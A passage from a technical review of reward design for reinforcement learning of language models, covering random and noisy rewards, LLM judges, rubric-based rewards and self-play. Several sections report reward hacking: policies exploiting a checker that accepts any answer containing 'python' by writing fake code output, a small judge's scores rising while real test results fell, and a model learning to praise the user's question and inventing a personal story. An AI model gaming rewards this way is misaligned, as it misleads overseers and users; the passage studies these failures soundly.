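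This result is surprising because, if a coin toss decides each reward, every rollout's expected advantage is zero and the updates should cancel out. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) examines clipping, the rule that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. Under random rewards, clipped updates mainly change how varied the model's output is, and a less varied model may settle on behaviors that were already good. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) instead proposes that the training switches Qwen2.5 from reasoning to recalling answers from its pre-training data. Qwen's developers have acknowledged possible contamination because the training and validation parts of the MATH dataset are so similar.

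Memorised answers can't be the whole explanation. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo-2 on prompts that replaced the mathematics questions with strings of random tokens, and rewarded its outputs at random. Its accuracy on real held-out problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% when the prompt kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. Random tokens without that instruction gave a sharply different result. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. One OLMo-2 checkpoint also changed more than another when both trained on identical rollouts and rewards, so a model's state after earlier training matters more than its brand. Some of the gain may come from learning to finish an answer in the required form.

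These experiments limit what anyone can conclude from a rising score, because a reward can raise the score by bringing out a habit the model already has, without indicating which answers are right. This matters especially for Qwen models, which Yue and colleagues used for most of their experiments and which appear throughout research on rubrics and self-play. A gain on Qwen2.5-Math is weak evidence for a new reward unless the same model gains clearly less from random rewards. Repeating the result on a second model family makes it more convincing.

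Wrong rewards still do some harm. In one study covered by Gupta and Joshi's survey, training on a model's own wrong answers as if they were correct led to a MATH-500 score 9 points lower than training on clean data. The study also found that 16.4% of the supposedly wrong labels were correct, because the original answer key was incomplete or the checker had failed to recognise an equivalent answer. This may partly explain why training appears to tolerate wrong labels.

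### How good does a judge have to be?

If rewards were the bottleneck, more accurate ones should produce better policies. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (September 2026), the study in which Plesner and colleagues trained on physicians' criteria, tests this with real judges and no added errors. The researchers screened 52 language models as judges and used 12 of them to train Qwen3 policies of three sizes on medical conversations from HealthBench. They also trained the largest policy on legal and financial questions from PRBench, a similar collection. They used three more expensive models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, as the reference for both the judges' accuracy and the finished policies.

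The table gives results for some of the judges on difficult HealthBench conversations. F1 measures agreement with the reference models, where 1 is perfect.

| Judge used in training | F1 | 8B policy | 4B policy | 1.7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
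| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

As a judge, Gemma 4 26B cost $0.45 per 1,000 tasks, compared with $133.20 for Claude Opus 4.6 with the more careful grading method. Averaged over all three subjects, policies trained with Gemma scored within about 1 point out of 100 of those trained with the best judge in each setting. But training with Qwen3 8B, which had the same F1 as Gemma, halved the largest policy's score, and the researchers could not explain why. With LFM2 24B as judge, the smallest policy's answers shrank from 808 tokens to about one.

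The study therefore found no general level of error below which training works. Some cheap judges worked well, but average agreement didn't reliably identify them. The team did not train with the expensive reference judges, run controlled repeats or test whether policies exploited a judge's biases. On PRBench, answers grew from roughly 2,000 tokens to nearly the 5,000-token limit under every judge, and the added text could be useful detail or padding.

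In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python exercises, each with three tests, and introduced errors by flipping test results at random. In the main experiment, a flip reversed every result for all the rollouts in a group. Without these errors in training, the model passed 89% of tests. Its score stayed within 1 point of that when up to 20% of groups were flipped, fell about 2 points at 30%, and dropped substantially at 40%. Validation used only 90 problems, so the uncertainty at 20% ranges from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

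Flipping the rewards of a whole group is also a mild kind of error. Rewards of 1, 0, 0, 0 become 0, 1, 1, 1, which exactly reverses the advantages. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is 1 − 2p times the correct one. At 20%, the successful rollout's average advantage falls from 1.73 to 1.04 but stays positive. Flipping rollouts or single tests separately can change the ranking within a group. At a rate of 10%, this did more damage, lowering the best score from 0.900 to about 0.86.

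### Errors that a policy can learn

The same averaging works for random errors in general. Suppose a checker rejects 20% of right answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones, regardless of what they contain. A right answer then earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.1. The difference is 0.7 instead of 1, so the policy learns more slowly but in the right direction. In general, the difference is

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

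If J is zero, the rewards contain no information about correctness, and if it is negative, they favour wrong answers. In practice, training can fail even when J is positive. In results that Gupta and Joshi collected, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards were reversed on 30% of questions, although J was still 0.4. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on MATH-500 with 40% reversed, compared with 76% without errors.

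A systematic error depends on some feature of the answer, such as a word or a format, that a policy can learn to produce. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted such errors in a checker for sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. When the checker rejected right answers in one common format, the policy dropped the format and eventually did almost as well as with a correct checker. Accepting wrong answers was more dangerous. When the checker accepted those that were close enough to the truth, the policy soon wrote almost nothing else. By about step 50, nearly every rollout got full marks, which left GRPO with almost no differences in reward to learn from.

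Egashira and colleagues also had the checker accept any answer that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy opened with it, kept most of its correct working and levelled off at 64% accuracy. When the word was "python", the policy began writing what looked like program code followed by invented output, and accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 86% under a correct checker. The error rate at the start didn't predict this. A trigger is dangerous if it appears often enough for the policy to discover it and reliably gets more reward than solving the problem does. A trigger that worked only half the time didn't cause this harm.

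The coding study by Plesner and colleagues therefore shows only that training tolerates random errors. Their medical study used real judges, whose errors are probably not all random, and didn't separate the random ones from the rest. When the coding team replaced the test suite with a 4-billion-parameter judge, the judge's scores rose while the policy's results on the real tests fell, as one would expect from reward hacking. A 30-billion-parameter judge did much better, with a best score of 0.871 against 0.704 for the smaller one. A good reward can therefore be noisy, as long as it has no weakness that the policy can find.

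### When no rollout meets a criterion

Even a perfect judge teaches nothing about behaviour that never occurs. Suppose the patient with the tight chest gets four replies, and four equally weighted criteria determine the reward:

| Reply | Asks if the pain spreads | Says when to call an ambulance | Uses plain words | Asks about medicines | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | No | No | 0.50 | +1 |
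| B | No | No | Yes | No | 0.25 | −1 |
| C | Yes | Yes | No | No | 0.50 | +1 |
| D | No | No | Yes | No | 0.25 | −1 |

No reply asks about medicines, so that criterion lowers all four rewards equally and has no effect on the advantages. Both replies that meet the plain-words criterion have below-average totals, so training makes plain words less likely even though the rubric rewards them.

Both problems are common. *Enhancing Rubric-based RL via Self-Distillation* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Qwen3-4B was trained on medical questions, over 83% of groups had at least one criterion that no rollout met. In over 57%, the replies that met a particular criterion got no net encouragement. More sampling, or a policy that already asks about medicines now and then, would help with the unmet criteria. The plain-words problem comes from adding the criterion scores into a single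 number, so it is a fault in how training uses the reward.

The training method RuscaRL (2025) addresses unmet criteria by giving the policy some of the rubric as hints while it writes rollouts. If a hint tells the policy to ask about medicines, it probably will, and the judge can then reward it for asking. Xia and colleagues object that the policy learns to continue text it wrote with help, but in use it has to continue text it wrote without help, where an early mistake can disrupt everything after it. A trainer can reduce this mismatch by withdrawing the hints as training goes on.

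Xia and colleagues' own method keeps the rollouts free of hints. It shows the missing criterion to a second copy of the model, compares the two copies' predictions for each next token, and pushes the policy's predictions towards those of the informed copy. For criteria such as using plain words, it finds the tokens responsible and rewards them even when the whole reply scored badly. The method beat GRPO by 3.2 points on average for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 and reached GRPO's final level in about half the steps. Since it uses the same kind of criterion-by-criterion marks, ordinary GRPO must have been leaving some of the information in those marks unused.

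Hints can also supply knowledge. If a criterion is that a reply should mention a particular drug interaction, showing it to the policy reveals the interaction. The rubric then transfers knowledge to the policy, as a teacher model does in distillation, as well as providing a reward.

### Observations that would separate the views

The HealthBench experiments are a small direct test because they vary the reward and the starting model separately. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, policies of 8, 4 and 1.7 billion parameters gained 0.18, 0.16 and 0.18, so they finished in the same order they started. With the largest policy held fixed, ten of the twelve judges produced final scores between 0.27 and 0.34, and the other two produced lower ones. These results suggest that a judge has to be good enough to avoid very poor results, but beyond that the starting model matters at least as much as the choice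 of judge. However, these are mostly single runs on small models, and no judge in the study was perfect.

Another test uses groups in which every rollout fails. Suppose all eight attempts at a proof are wrong, but one contains the right first step. If the policy starts improving again when the reward gives credit for that step, the pass/fail reward was limiting progress. If no attempt contains the first step, a finer reward can't help, and progress has to come from a hint, a better starting model or many more samples. Training some policies with partial credit and others with hints, using the same amount of compute for each, would show which situation is more common.

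The most useful evidence on whether pre-training sets the ceiling on a model's abilities would be pass@k for large k after long training on varied tasks, measured on problems written after the base model's training data ended. A control run with random rewards would show how much of any gain came from behavior the base model already had. If the policy trained on true rewards solved many problems that neither the base model nor the control solved in thousands of attempts, the ceiling claim would be hard to maintain. This test needs a checker. For an essay or medical advice, someone has to decide which of the thousands of answers count as successes, and if a judge decides, an answer may pass only because the judge made a mistake.

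## The case for rubrics as rewards

A judge should make fewer mistakes if it has less to decide at once. Without a rubric, a judge scoring a reply about chest tightness out of ten has to work out what a good reply would contain, check whether this one contains it, and decide how much each omission matters. A rubric settles most of this beforehand. The judge then answers narrower questions, such as whether the reply includes advice on when to call an ambulance, and a formula turns the answers into a reward.

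### Why small questions might be easier to grade

The word "rubric" comes from education, where it means a marking guide. In the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a holistic rubric gives a single overall mark, an analytic rubric gives separate scores for qualities such as clarity and accuracy, and an atomic rubric is a list of yes/no statements. The case for rubrics as rewards rests mainly on the atomic form.

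Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) gave an early reason for grading with narrow questions. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, they observed that language models are more accurate at specific tasks, such as deciding whether a text contains an apology, than at rating a whole answer against a long policy. They gave no figures for this comparison, but they did test models of four sizes on the narrow questions, using 518 answers they had labelled by hand. The smallest model was right 44% of the time, worse than a coin toss, and the largest 94%, so narrow questions still need a capable judge. These figures are probably too high, because the team had tuned its grading prompts on the same 518 answers.

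Rubrics can also make the reward less noisy by averaging several verdicts. Suppose a judge gets each yes/no question wrong 10% of the time. If the reward depends on one question, its standard deviation for a given answer is 0.3. If the reward is the average of ten verdicts with independent errors, the standard deviation falls to about 0.09. But one judge's errors may well be correlated. If a confident tone biases the judge, it may score all ten questions too high, and averaging won't correct that.

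A rubric also allows more distinct scores than a pass/fail verdict. Ten equally weighted criteria allow eleven different rewards instead of two, so fewer groups of rollouts end in a tie, which would give the policy no training signal.

Finally, people can read a rubric and correct it. In one of OpenAI's experiments, some annotators ranking replies about self-harm preferred those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help users in other countries. Fixing this in a reward model requires relabelling old comparisons or collecting new ones, whereas fixing a written rule only requires editing a sentence.

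### From principles to checklists

Rubric rewards developed from attempts to replace human comparisons with written instructions. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic drew up about ten principles and had a model decide which of two answers better satisfied one of them. They trained a preference model on those choices and on human judgements of helpfulness, then used it as the reward. Mu and colleagues objected that a principle such as choosing the less harmful response leaves the judge to decide what counts as harmful. They instead wrote specific propositions, for example that a refusal contains a short apology or that it criticises the user. A grading model estimated the probability that each proposition was true, and they added a weighted sum of these estimates directly to the reward model's score. On a measure that combines safety with usefulness, their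 policy scored 97.1, compared with 91.7 for one trained on human safety feedback and 95.8 for one trained only to be helpful.

OpenAI's propositions applied to whole classes of request, whereas HealthBench, a test the company released in 2025, has separate criteria for each conversation. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped to create 5,000 conversations and about 48,000 criteria, or nearly ten per conversation. GPT-4.1 grades the answers, and OpenAI found that it agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with one another. That is reassuring for a test, but training will push a policy towards answers on which the grader and doctors disagree, whereas ordinary test answers are not selected in this way.

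### How a rubric becomes a reward

The standard account of how to train on such criteria is *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The team worked at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and presented the paper at the ICLR conference in 2026.

The researchers began with about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific questions that already had reference answers. For each question, a stronger model (GPT-4o for medicine, o3-mini for science) used the question and its reference answer to write a rubric. The instructions asked for 7 to 20 criteria, and the rubrics averaged 7.5. Each criterion had to make sense on its own, so that a judge with no medical training could apply it. The model also assigned each criterion a category, which the researchers converted into a weight: 1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfall. Pitfalls are common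 mistakes, and the researchers phrased them positively for training, as in "avoids misinformation", so that an answer gains credit for avoiding them.

The policy then wrote 16 rollouts for a question, and the judge decided whether each one met each criterion. The reward is the weight of the criteria met as a fraction of the total weight:

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here k is the number of criteria, wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't. Dividing by the total weight keeps every reward between 0 and 1, however long the rubric. If a rubric has a single criterion, "matches the known answer", and a program checks it, the formula gives the reward used in RLVR. GRPO works unchanged with rubrics that have more criteria.

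Gunjal and colleagues call this explicit aggregation. They also tried implicit aggregation, in which the judge reads all the criteria with their categories and gives the answer a single score from 1 to 10. No one has to choose numerical weights, but the judge again has to decide how much each omission matters.

### A worked example

One of the medical questions is how much sodium bicarbonate a 50-year-old, 65 kg man with severe metabolic acidosis (dangerously acidic blood) should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula multiplies his base deficit (a measure of the acidity, here 40) by his weight and by 0.3, which gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq). The initial dose in the reference answer is only about 150 mEq, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky.

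In an invented example, answer A applies the formula, says the acidosis is severe and needs caution, and then recommends all 780 mEq. Answer B recommends about 150 mEq and explains the danger of correcting too fast, but shows no calculation.

| Criterion | Category | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the correct formula | Essential | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | Essential | 1.0 | No | Yes |
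| Explains why the first correction is only partial | Important | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Shows the calculation of 780 mEq, then notes the safer dose | Important | 0.7 | Half | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | Important | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Says that the base deficit means severe acidosis | Optional | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Does not overlook the risks of overcorrection | Pitfall | 0.9 | No | Yes |

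The weights total 5.3. Answer A meets the criteria on the formula, the patient's data and the base deficit, which together are worth 2.0, so its reward is 2.0/5.3, or 0.38. It half-meets the calculation criterion, because it reaches 780 mEq but doesn't mention a safer dose. If a lenient judge gives it credit for that criterion, the reward rises to 2.7/5.3, or 0.51.

Answer B scores 2.6/5.3, or 0.49. A strict judge gives the safe answer the higher reward, but a lenient one gives it to the dangerous answer. The ranking therefore depends on a single debatable verdict, on a criterion that isn't Essential. If these were the only two rollouts in a group, GRPO with the lenient judge would give the dangerous answer an advantage of +1 and the safe one −1, which would train the policy toward the dangerous answer.

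The example shows that a weighted sum lets an answer make up for missing an Essential criterion, even though the instructions for writing rubrics say that missing one makes an answer invalid. A developer could add a veto that reduces the whole reward to zero if an answer gives a dangerous dose. The veto would have to apply to that criterion alone, because if missing any Essential criterion meant a zero, answer B would also get zero for leaving out the formula, and the two answers would tie.

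Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, criticise the weighted sum more generally. Different sets of verdicts can earn the same reward, and a fixed weight reflects how much a criterion ought to matter, without regard to how well it distinguishes the current rollouts. They borrow a model from educational testing. In its usual form, the probability that an answer of quality θ meets a criterion is

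1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where b is the criterion's difficulty and a is its discrimination, or how sharply the probability rises with quality. For a criterion with b = 0 and a = 2, an answer of quality −1 has a 12% chance of a yes and an answer of quality 1 has an 88% chance. With a = 0.5 the chances are 38% and 62%, so a yes says much less about quality. Yazdani and colleagues train a network to predict both numbers from the prompt and the text of the criterion, and they estimate an answer's quality from the whole pattern of verdicts. The method assumes that better answers are more likely to meet every criterion. This could fail for the bicarbonate rubric if the answers that show the most arithmetic are also the ones that recommend the full dose.

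They also point out that judging each criterion separately takes more compute. With 16 rollouts and an average of 7.5 criteria, it requires about 120 verdicts per question, compared with 16 for an overall mark.

### What Gunjal and colleagues found

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B as the policy, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. For comparison, they also trained the same model on scores from 1 to 10 that the same judge gave without a rubric. The best rubric method improved on this baseline by up to 31% on HealthBench and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. These are relative gains, so a rise from 20 to 26 points would count as 30%.

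Implicit aggregation, in which the judge sees the rubric and gives one overall score, worked best. The weighted sum did less well, and Gunjal and colleagues describe fixed weights as brittle, though easier to interpret. Their main result therefore supports telling the judge what to look for, but doesn't show that scoring each criterion separately is better than giving one overall score. A fixed list of four general criteria, such as being correct and concise, did worse than rubrics written for each question because it missed what each question required.

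For a closer comparison, the researchers held out 1,000 HealthBench conversations for testing and trained on about 3,500 of the others. All the rubric runs in this table used implicit aggregation.

| How the policy was trained | Score on the held-out conversations (%) |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4 |
| Direct mark from 1 to 10 | 23.9 |
| Mark from 1 to 10, with the reference answer in view | 31.7 |
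| Machine-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0 |
| Physicians' own rubric | 34.8 |
| Machine-written rubric based on the reference answer | 35.9 |

Showing the judge a reference answer raised the score by 7.8 points over direct grading, and giving it a rubric written without a reference answer raised the score by 8.1. That difference is too small to show that either is better. A rubric written from the reference answer raised the score by 12.0 points. This is less than the sum of the separate gains, so the rubric and the reference answer probably supply some of the same information. If a good reference answer already exists, turning it into a rubric seems to add about 4 points over showing it to the judge. If none exists, a machine-written rubric may do about as well as a reference answer would.

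The smaller differences are hard to interpret because an apparently identical setup, with o3-mini writing rubrics from reference answers, scored 35.9 in this comparison and 37.2 in another, a gap of 1.3 points that the paper doesn't explain. The score with machine-written rubrics was only 1.1 points higher than with the physicians' rubrics, so the result isn't evidence that machines write better rubrics.

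In the other comparison, Gunjal and colleagues removed parts of the rubric. Keeping only the Essential criteria lowered the score from 37.2 to 34.9, which suggests that the minor criteria are useful. Removing the pitfalls made no difference. The researchers suspect that the machine-written pitfalls were poor, since writing a good one requires anticipating the mistakes a particular model will make. Removing the category labels raised the score to 38.8, so the judge did at least as well without being told which criteria mattered most.

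Which model wrote the rubrics made little difference. Policies trained on rubrics written without reference answers scored 34.2 when GPT-4o wrote them, 32.7 when Qwen-72B did, and 31.9 when Qwen-7B did. Qwen-7B is about the same size as the policy, yet its rubrics came within a point of those from Qwen-72B, a model ten times larger.

Rubrics also helped weaker judges, though unevenly. The policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge scored 26.7 with rubrics and 22.0 without. With the 14-billion-parameter judge, the scores were 25.0 and 24.9. In a separate test, about 3,000 answers that clinicians had approved were each paired with a version that another model had rewritten to be worse, and judges had to pick the better answer in each pair. Every judge chose more accurately with a rubric, and the smallest ones improved most.

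This gap may not reflect better answers, because HealthBench also uses rubrics for grading, and GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the test. A policy trained to score well when that judge applies one list of criteria has an advantage when the same judge applies another. Familiarity with the rubric format might explain the whole gap, but familiarity with the judge's general preferences can't, because the direct-mark policy was trained with the same judge.

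GPQA-Diamond avoids this problem because its questions are multiple-choice. The gain there was much smaller, and the researchers had selected the science questions for training to match GPQA's subjects. Still, that gain is the better evidence that training with rubrics can improve more than a model's ability to satisfy rubrics. The comparison with the direct mark also partly addresses the worry about Qwen models improving under random rewards, because the direct-mark policy should also have gained any improvement that Qwen2.5-7B gets from training of any kind.

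### Checklists against reward models

A fairer test of small questions would keep the judge the same and change only whether it gives one mark or many. Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) come close to this in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. They took 130,000 instructions from real chatbot conversations and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write a checklist for each. Because asking directly for a checklist tended to produce a restatement of the instruction, they first had smaller models write answers of varying quality, then asked the large model to list the ways these could fail and rate each item's importance from 0 to 100.

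The same large model then scored two answers to each instruction on every item, also from 0 to 100. Because these scores varied, the researchers averaged 25 of them. Language models are poor at tasks like counting letters, so for such items the model also wrote a small program, whose result counted for half the score. The weighted average over all items decided which answer was better. The researchers kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely. The policy didn't write new rollouts during training, so this tests checklists as a source of preferences, and GRPO might give different results.

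In the table below, IFEval, InFoBench and FollowBench measure how well a model follows the detailed constraints in an instruction. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval measure how often a judge prefers its answers to those of a reference model.

| Source of the preferences | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
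| Same judge, one overall mark | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Skywork, a leading reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| Checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

Training on the judge's checklist grades improved the policy on all five tests, while training on the same judge's overall marks made it slightly or clearly worse on all of them. The programs explain only part of this difference, because without them the checklist policy still scored 73.8 on FollowBench, 3.5 points above the policy trained on overall marks. This is the best direct support for the claim that a judge grades more usefully when it has specific questions to answer.

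An overall mark can fail to separate a good answer from a bad one. In one example from the data, the instruction was to translate "Hello how are you doing?" into Spanish. One answer was a correct translation, and the other mixed broken Spanish with fragments of several other languages. The judge gave both answers 100 when it had to give a single mark, but gave them 95.2 and 0, respectively, with the checklist. The program meant to check whether the text was Spanish gave both answers full marks, so here the judge had to compensate for the program's error.

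The paper's title overstates the results in the table. Training with the Skywork reward model worked slightly better than training with checklists on Arena-Hard, and far better on AlpacaEval. Checklists are better for following detailed instructions and more consistent across tests, but a good reward model can improve general conversation more.

Reward models also did better than checklists on RewardBench, which measures how often a scorer picks the answer that people prefer. In its hardest conversation category, the reward model Skywork scored 89.9% and the checklists 80.7%. On safety, Skywork scored 93.0% and the checklists 71.4%. Yet training with the checklists improved the policy's instruction following more, which agrees with Razin and colleagues' finding that the most accurate reward model doesn't always produce the best policy.

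The grading took 92 hours on a machine with eight H100 processors, while training on the results took about three hours. Averaging five scores instead of 25 cut the grading to 40 hours and preserved much of the benefit, though the policy became less reliable on the more ambiguous constraints. The judge was ten times the size of the policy, so some of the gain may come from the larger model's knowledge, as in distillation. But the policy trained on overall marks had the same judge and did not benefit from it, which weakens this objection.

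### Training a style

Yes/no questions work well for checking medical facts and explicit constraints, but less well for judging the quality of writing, which is the subject of *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025). The team, from Ant Group and Zhejiang University, collected more than 10,000 rubrics written by people, models or both together. Some rubrics applied to a single prompt and others to a whole type of task, and many used graded scales. The team trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on only about 5,000 examples and called the result Rubicon.

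Rubicon's average score on seven tests of writing, emotional understanding and instruction-following rose from 65.3 to 70.5, above the 68.1 of DeepSeek-V3, a model more than twenty times its size. Much of that gain came from one test, Judgemark, on which Rubicon gained 13.0 points. The average gain on the other six was 3.9. The researchers say that the model kept its general and reasoning abilities, and it did on most tests, but it lost 2.7 points on GPQA-Diamond and 4.3 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. It gained 4.2 points on the 2024 AIME, little more than one of the 30 problems.

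Training on rubrics for some qualities also lowered performance on others, which the team calls a seesaw effect. A model trained only on rubrics for creativity and empathy lost about 6 points on each of two tests of instruction-following. One trained only on rubrics for instruction-following lost 2.2 points on a test of emotional intelligence. Training first on strict instructions and then on open-ended writing reduced the effect. If the effect is general, a developer can't improve a model on everything just by pooling all the available rubrics.

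Huang and colleagues also found a plain weighted sum inadequate. They added vetoes, which cancel the whole reward when an answer fails a critical criterion. One veto gave a zero to any answer that opened by praising the user's question or that praised itself, because the policy had learned to raise its score that way. They also limited the extra credit for excelling at one quality, so that the policy would have to improve the others, and widened the differences between high scores, where good answers tend to cluster.

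One sample answer shows how much a rubric's omissions can matter. The prompt was "When in your life have you felt the most alive?" The original model replied that it had no personal experiences and offered to help the user think about the question. Rubicon described the third day of a solo trek through the Swiss Alps. The rubric that the researchers show for this style rewards an authentic voice, concrete detail and short, plain sentences, and penalises anything that sounds like AI. It has no criterion for whether the story is true. The answer doesn't follow the style very closely either, with lines like "My body was a symphony of ache". Whether it is better than the original depends on whether the user wanted fiction, which the rubric doesn't cover.

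### Partial credit for long tasks

Rubrics may be most useful where complete success is rare. In *Improving Multi-Turn Tool Use with GRPO* (2026), Dumitru, Rane and colleagues at Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-14B on 3,000 office tasks involving software tools such as calendars, email and customer databases. Each task had its own rubric. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged every item from the record of the model's actions, and the reward was the fraction of essential items passed. A rollout that passed three of five essential items got 0.6, where a pass/fail reward would have given it zero. More than 85% of rollouts didn't fully solve their task, so with a pass/fail reward many groups of rollouts would have contained no success.

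One of their examples asks for a review of billing complaints, including which billing ticket was resolved first. The model retrieved the billing tickets but picked the wrong one. It then mistook a customer-feedback product for a publicly traded company, fetched share prices, and wrongly reported that billing tickets had fallen by 100%. The final answer is useless, but a rubric can still give credit for retrieving the tickets.

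After training, the model met 30.4% of rubric items on MCP Atlas, a test of tool use, up from 23.5%. The share of tasks on which it met at least three-quarters of the items rose from 7.7% to 17.3%. It also learned to stop when it had finished, instead of continuing until it hit its action limit. These are large improvements, but the published comparison is only with the model before training. Showing that partial credit made the difference would also require a comparison with a model trained on pass/fail rewards. MCP Atlas itself uses rubrics for grading. Scale sells such data, and the article ends with an invitation to ask about the training set.

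In a smaller study, *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with rubrics derived from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents. The judge could consult material from the documents that was hidden from the model being trained. The trained model improved on four mathematics and science tests unrelated to the documents. This result is harder to dismiss than a similar one on Qwen, because Llama models gained little from random rewards in earlier experiments.

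The other doubt is that a policy can satisfy more criteria simply by writing more. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a small experiment in which Qwen3-4B-Instruct was trained on about 320 prompts, each with seven or eight expert-checked criteria. On 81 other prompts, the model's average rubric score rose from 0.756 to 0.795, while its answers became a third shorter. The researchers had also used those 81 prompts to choose the best version of the model, so the gain is probably somewhat exaggerated, but that choice is unlikely to explain the drop in length.

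Both of these studies add up a rubric's criteria without distinguishing the skills they test. *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (2026) groups criteria by the ability they require and trains the policy more on its weakest abilities. It reports gains of up to 7.4 points over the starting model on science questions and up to 7.6 over training that ignores these groups. As with Xia and colleagues' method for unmet criteria, the gain comes from using information that the usual single score discards.

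### Which developers use rubrics

Several large companies have published experiments with rubrics. Anthropic and OpenAI developed the early forms for safety, the checklist paper's lead author did the work at Apple, and Ant Group released the weights of Rubicon. Mu and colleagues designed their method for a developer that regularly retrains its chatbot as its policies change, though they tested it with a simplified policy. These experiments show that the companies have studied rubrics, but a technical report stating that a company trained its main models with them is stronger evidence of adoption. The supply of rubrics is also growing. Scale sells rubric-based training data, and *RubricHub* offers about 110,000 machine-written rubrics.

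## The case for self-play

Someone has to write the rubrics, and also each task that a checker marks. Self-play, an idea from board games, is meant to remove this work by having a model provide its own opponents or problems.

### Why it worked in Go and chess

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. Its developers gave it the rules and no human games, and it came to play better than any person. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, count such systems among the most compelling examples of superhuman AI. (This is Yuxiang Wei, at Meta; Jason Wei proposed the rule about verification.)

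Board games suit self-play because their rules are exact. A program can list the legal moves in any position and recognise the end of a game, so it can play millions of games without human supervision. The rules also determine the winner with certainty, so the reward always matches winning. Because the games are zero-sum (one player's gain is the other's loss), two copies of a program can't both increase their reward by cooperating.

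The opponent also improves in step with the player, because it is the same program. Someone who always loses to grandmasters or always beats beginners can't tell from the results which moves were better. Evenly matched players each win about half the time if draws are rare, which is when a win-or-lose reward carries the most information. Self-play, unlike a fixed set of tasks, maintains this balance automatically.

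### The hope for language models

If language models could train through self-play, developers could use computation to generate the tasks and rewards they lack. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) call the need for ever more data a fundamental bottleneck and propose that one model write increasingly difficult instructions for itself. Their experiment used a reward model to score the answers, so it replaced the human-written tasks but not the estimated reward.

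*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds a longer-term reason for self-play. If AI systems become more capable than people, they may have little left to learn from problems written by people. Writing enough good problems may become unsustainable well before then.

Wei and colleagues share the ambition but doubt that a model can achieve it with almost no outside data. They imagine a person learning from nothing but a Python interpreter, the program that runs Python code. That person could master every detail of the language but would never discover what programmers have learned from building real software, because none of it follows from the rules of Python. Through self-play of this kind, a model can work out the consequences of what it already knows and of the rules it plays by, but it can't learn other facts.

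Self-play for language models takes two main forms. In competitive self-play, the reward comes from winning a game played in language. In task-setting self-play, a proposer writes problems and a solver answers them.

### Winning at word games

*Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2024) used a game called Adversarial Taboo. The attacker knows a secret word and, without saying it first, tries to make the defender say it unwittingly. The defender tries to work out the word and may guess at any time, winning if the guess is correct and losing if it is wrong. If neither player wins within a set number of turns, the game is a draw. A program can decide the result by searching the defender's text for the word.

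The Tencent team trained LLaMA-2-7B and Baichuan-2-13B with secret words from a list of the 50,000 most common English words. The models couldn't follow the rules reliably at first, so they began by imitating games that GPT-4 had played against itself. In each of the three rounds of self-play that followed, a copy of the model played both sides, and training made the winner's moves more likely. The researchers also mixed in ordinary examples of instructions and answers to preserve the models' general abilities.

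The table gives the average (a geometric mean) over eight tests of reasoning and knowledge, none of which involves the game.

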